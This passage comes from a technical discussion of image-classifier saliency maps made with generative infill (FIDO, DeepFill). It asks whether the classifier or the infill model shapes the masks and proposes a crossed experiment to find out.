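which turns each logit into the logarithm of the class probability and gives every image the same implicit density. In the earlier example with two masked images, it changes the "robin" logits from 6 and 5 to about −0.05 and −0.01, so the search selects the second image instead of the first. If the masks for real photographs hardly changed under this function, Srinivas and Fleuret's objection would be correct in principle but would make little difference in practice.

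Published studies contain parts of this comparison. Chang and colleagues kept a ResNet fixed and changed the infill. To measure artefacts, they computed the share of each map that lay outside the box around the object in 1,971 photographs, and this share was smallest with the GAN. They also kept the GAN fixed and explained AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. In one photograph of a bird, AlexNet's map emphasised the body, while the other two emphasised the head. Chang and colleagues judged these differences between classifiers by eye, so their results don't show whether the classifier or the infill affects the maps more. Chanchal and colleagues reported how much the pixel sets for different fixed colours overlap, which gives some idea of how much an explanation can change when the heuristic infill changes.

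When Agarwal and Nguyen went from ImageNet to Places365, they changed the classifier, the infill model and the photographs together. Their results show that the benefits of generative infill aren't limited to one pair of models, but don't isolate the effect of either model. They also replaced DeepFill-v1 with DeepFill-v2 and reported no significant change in their overall results. This is only weak evidence that the infill model matters little, because the two versions may make similar errors, and average scores can stay the same while individual maps change.

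The size of each swap affects the results of the full design too. Replacing ResNet-50 with AlexNet is probably a larger change than replacing one version of DeepFill with the next, so the classifier could appear more influential only because the researcher chose more varied classifiers. Using several models of each kind would reduce this effect, though the result would still apply only to models like those in the study.

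The researcher should also test every classifier with every infill model, because the effect of one can depend on the other. Suppose one classifier recognises robins by the red breast and another by the beak, and only one of two infill models paints red breasts on headless or partly hidden robins. Switching infill models can then move the first classifier's mask from the head to the breast while the second's stays on the head. A researcher who tested only one of these classifiers could conclude that the infill model is very important or that it doesn't matter, depending on which classifier they chose.

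Masks that stay the same when the classifier changes are harder to interpret. The two classifiers may use the same pixels, or the infill may be hiding a difference between them, as conditional infill did in the two-pixel example. The pictures with a corner mark could show which is true if a second classifier were trained on pictures in which the mark determines the class and the digit is random. The researcher would then know that one classifier uses only the digit and the other only the mark. If the masks for both classifiers looked alike with an infill model that had learned to associate the digit with the mark, but differed with infill that did not depend on the visible pixels, the similarity would come from the infill model.

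These tests don't require unusual resources. Chang and colleagues report that FIDO takes about a minute per photograph. At that speed, testing three classifiers with three infill models on 100 photographs, with two random runs for each pairing, would take about 30 hours on one graphics processor.
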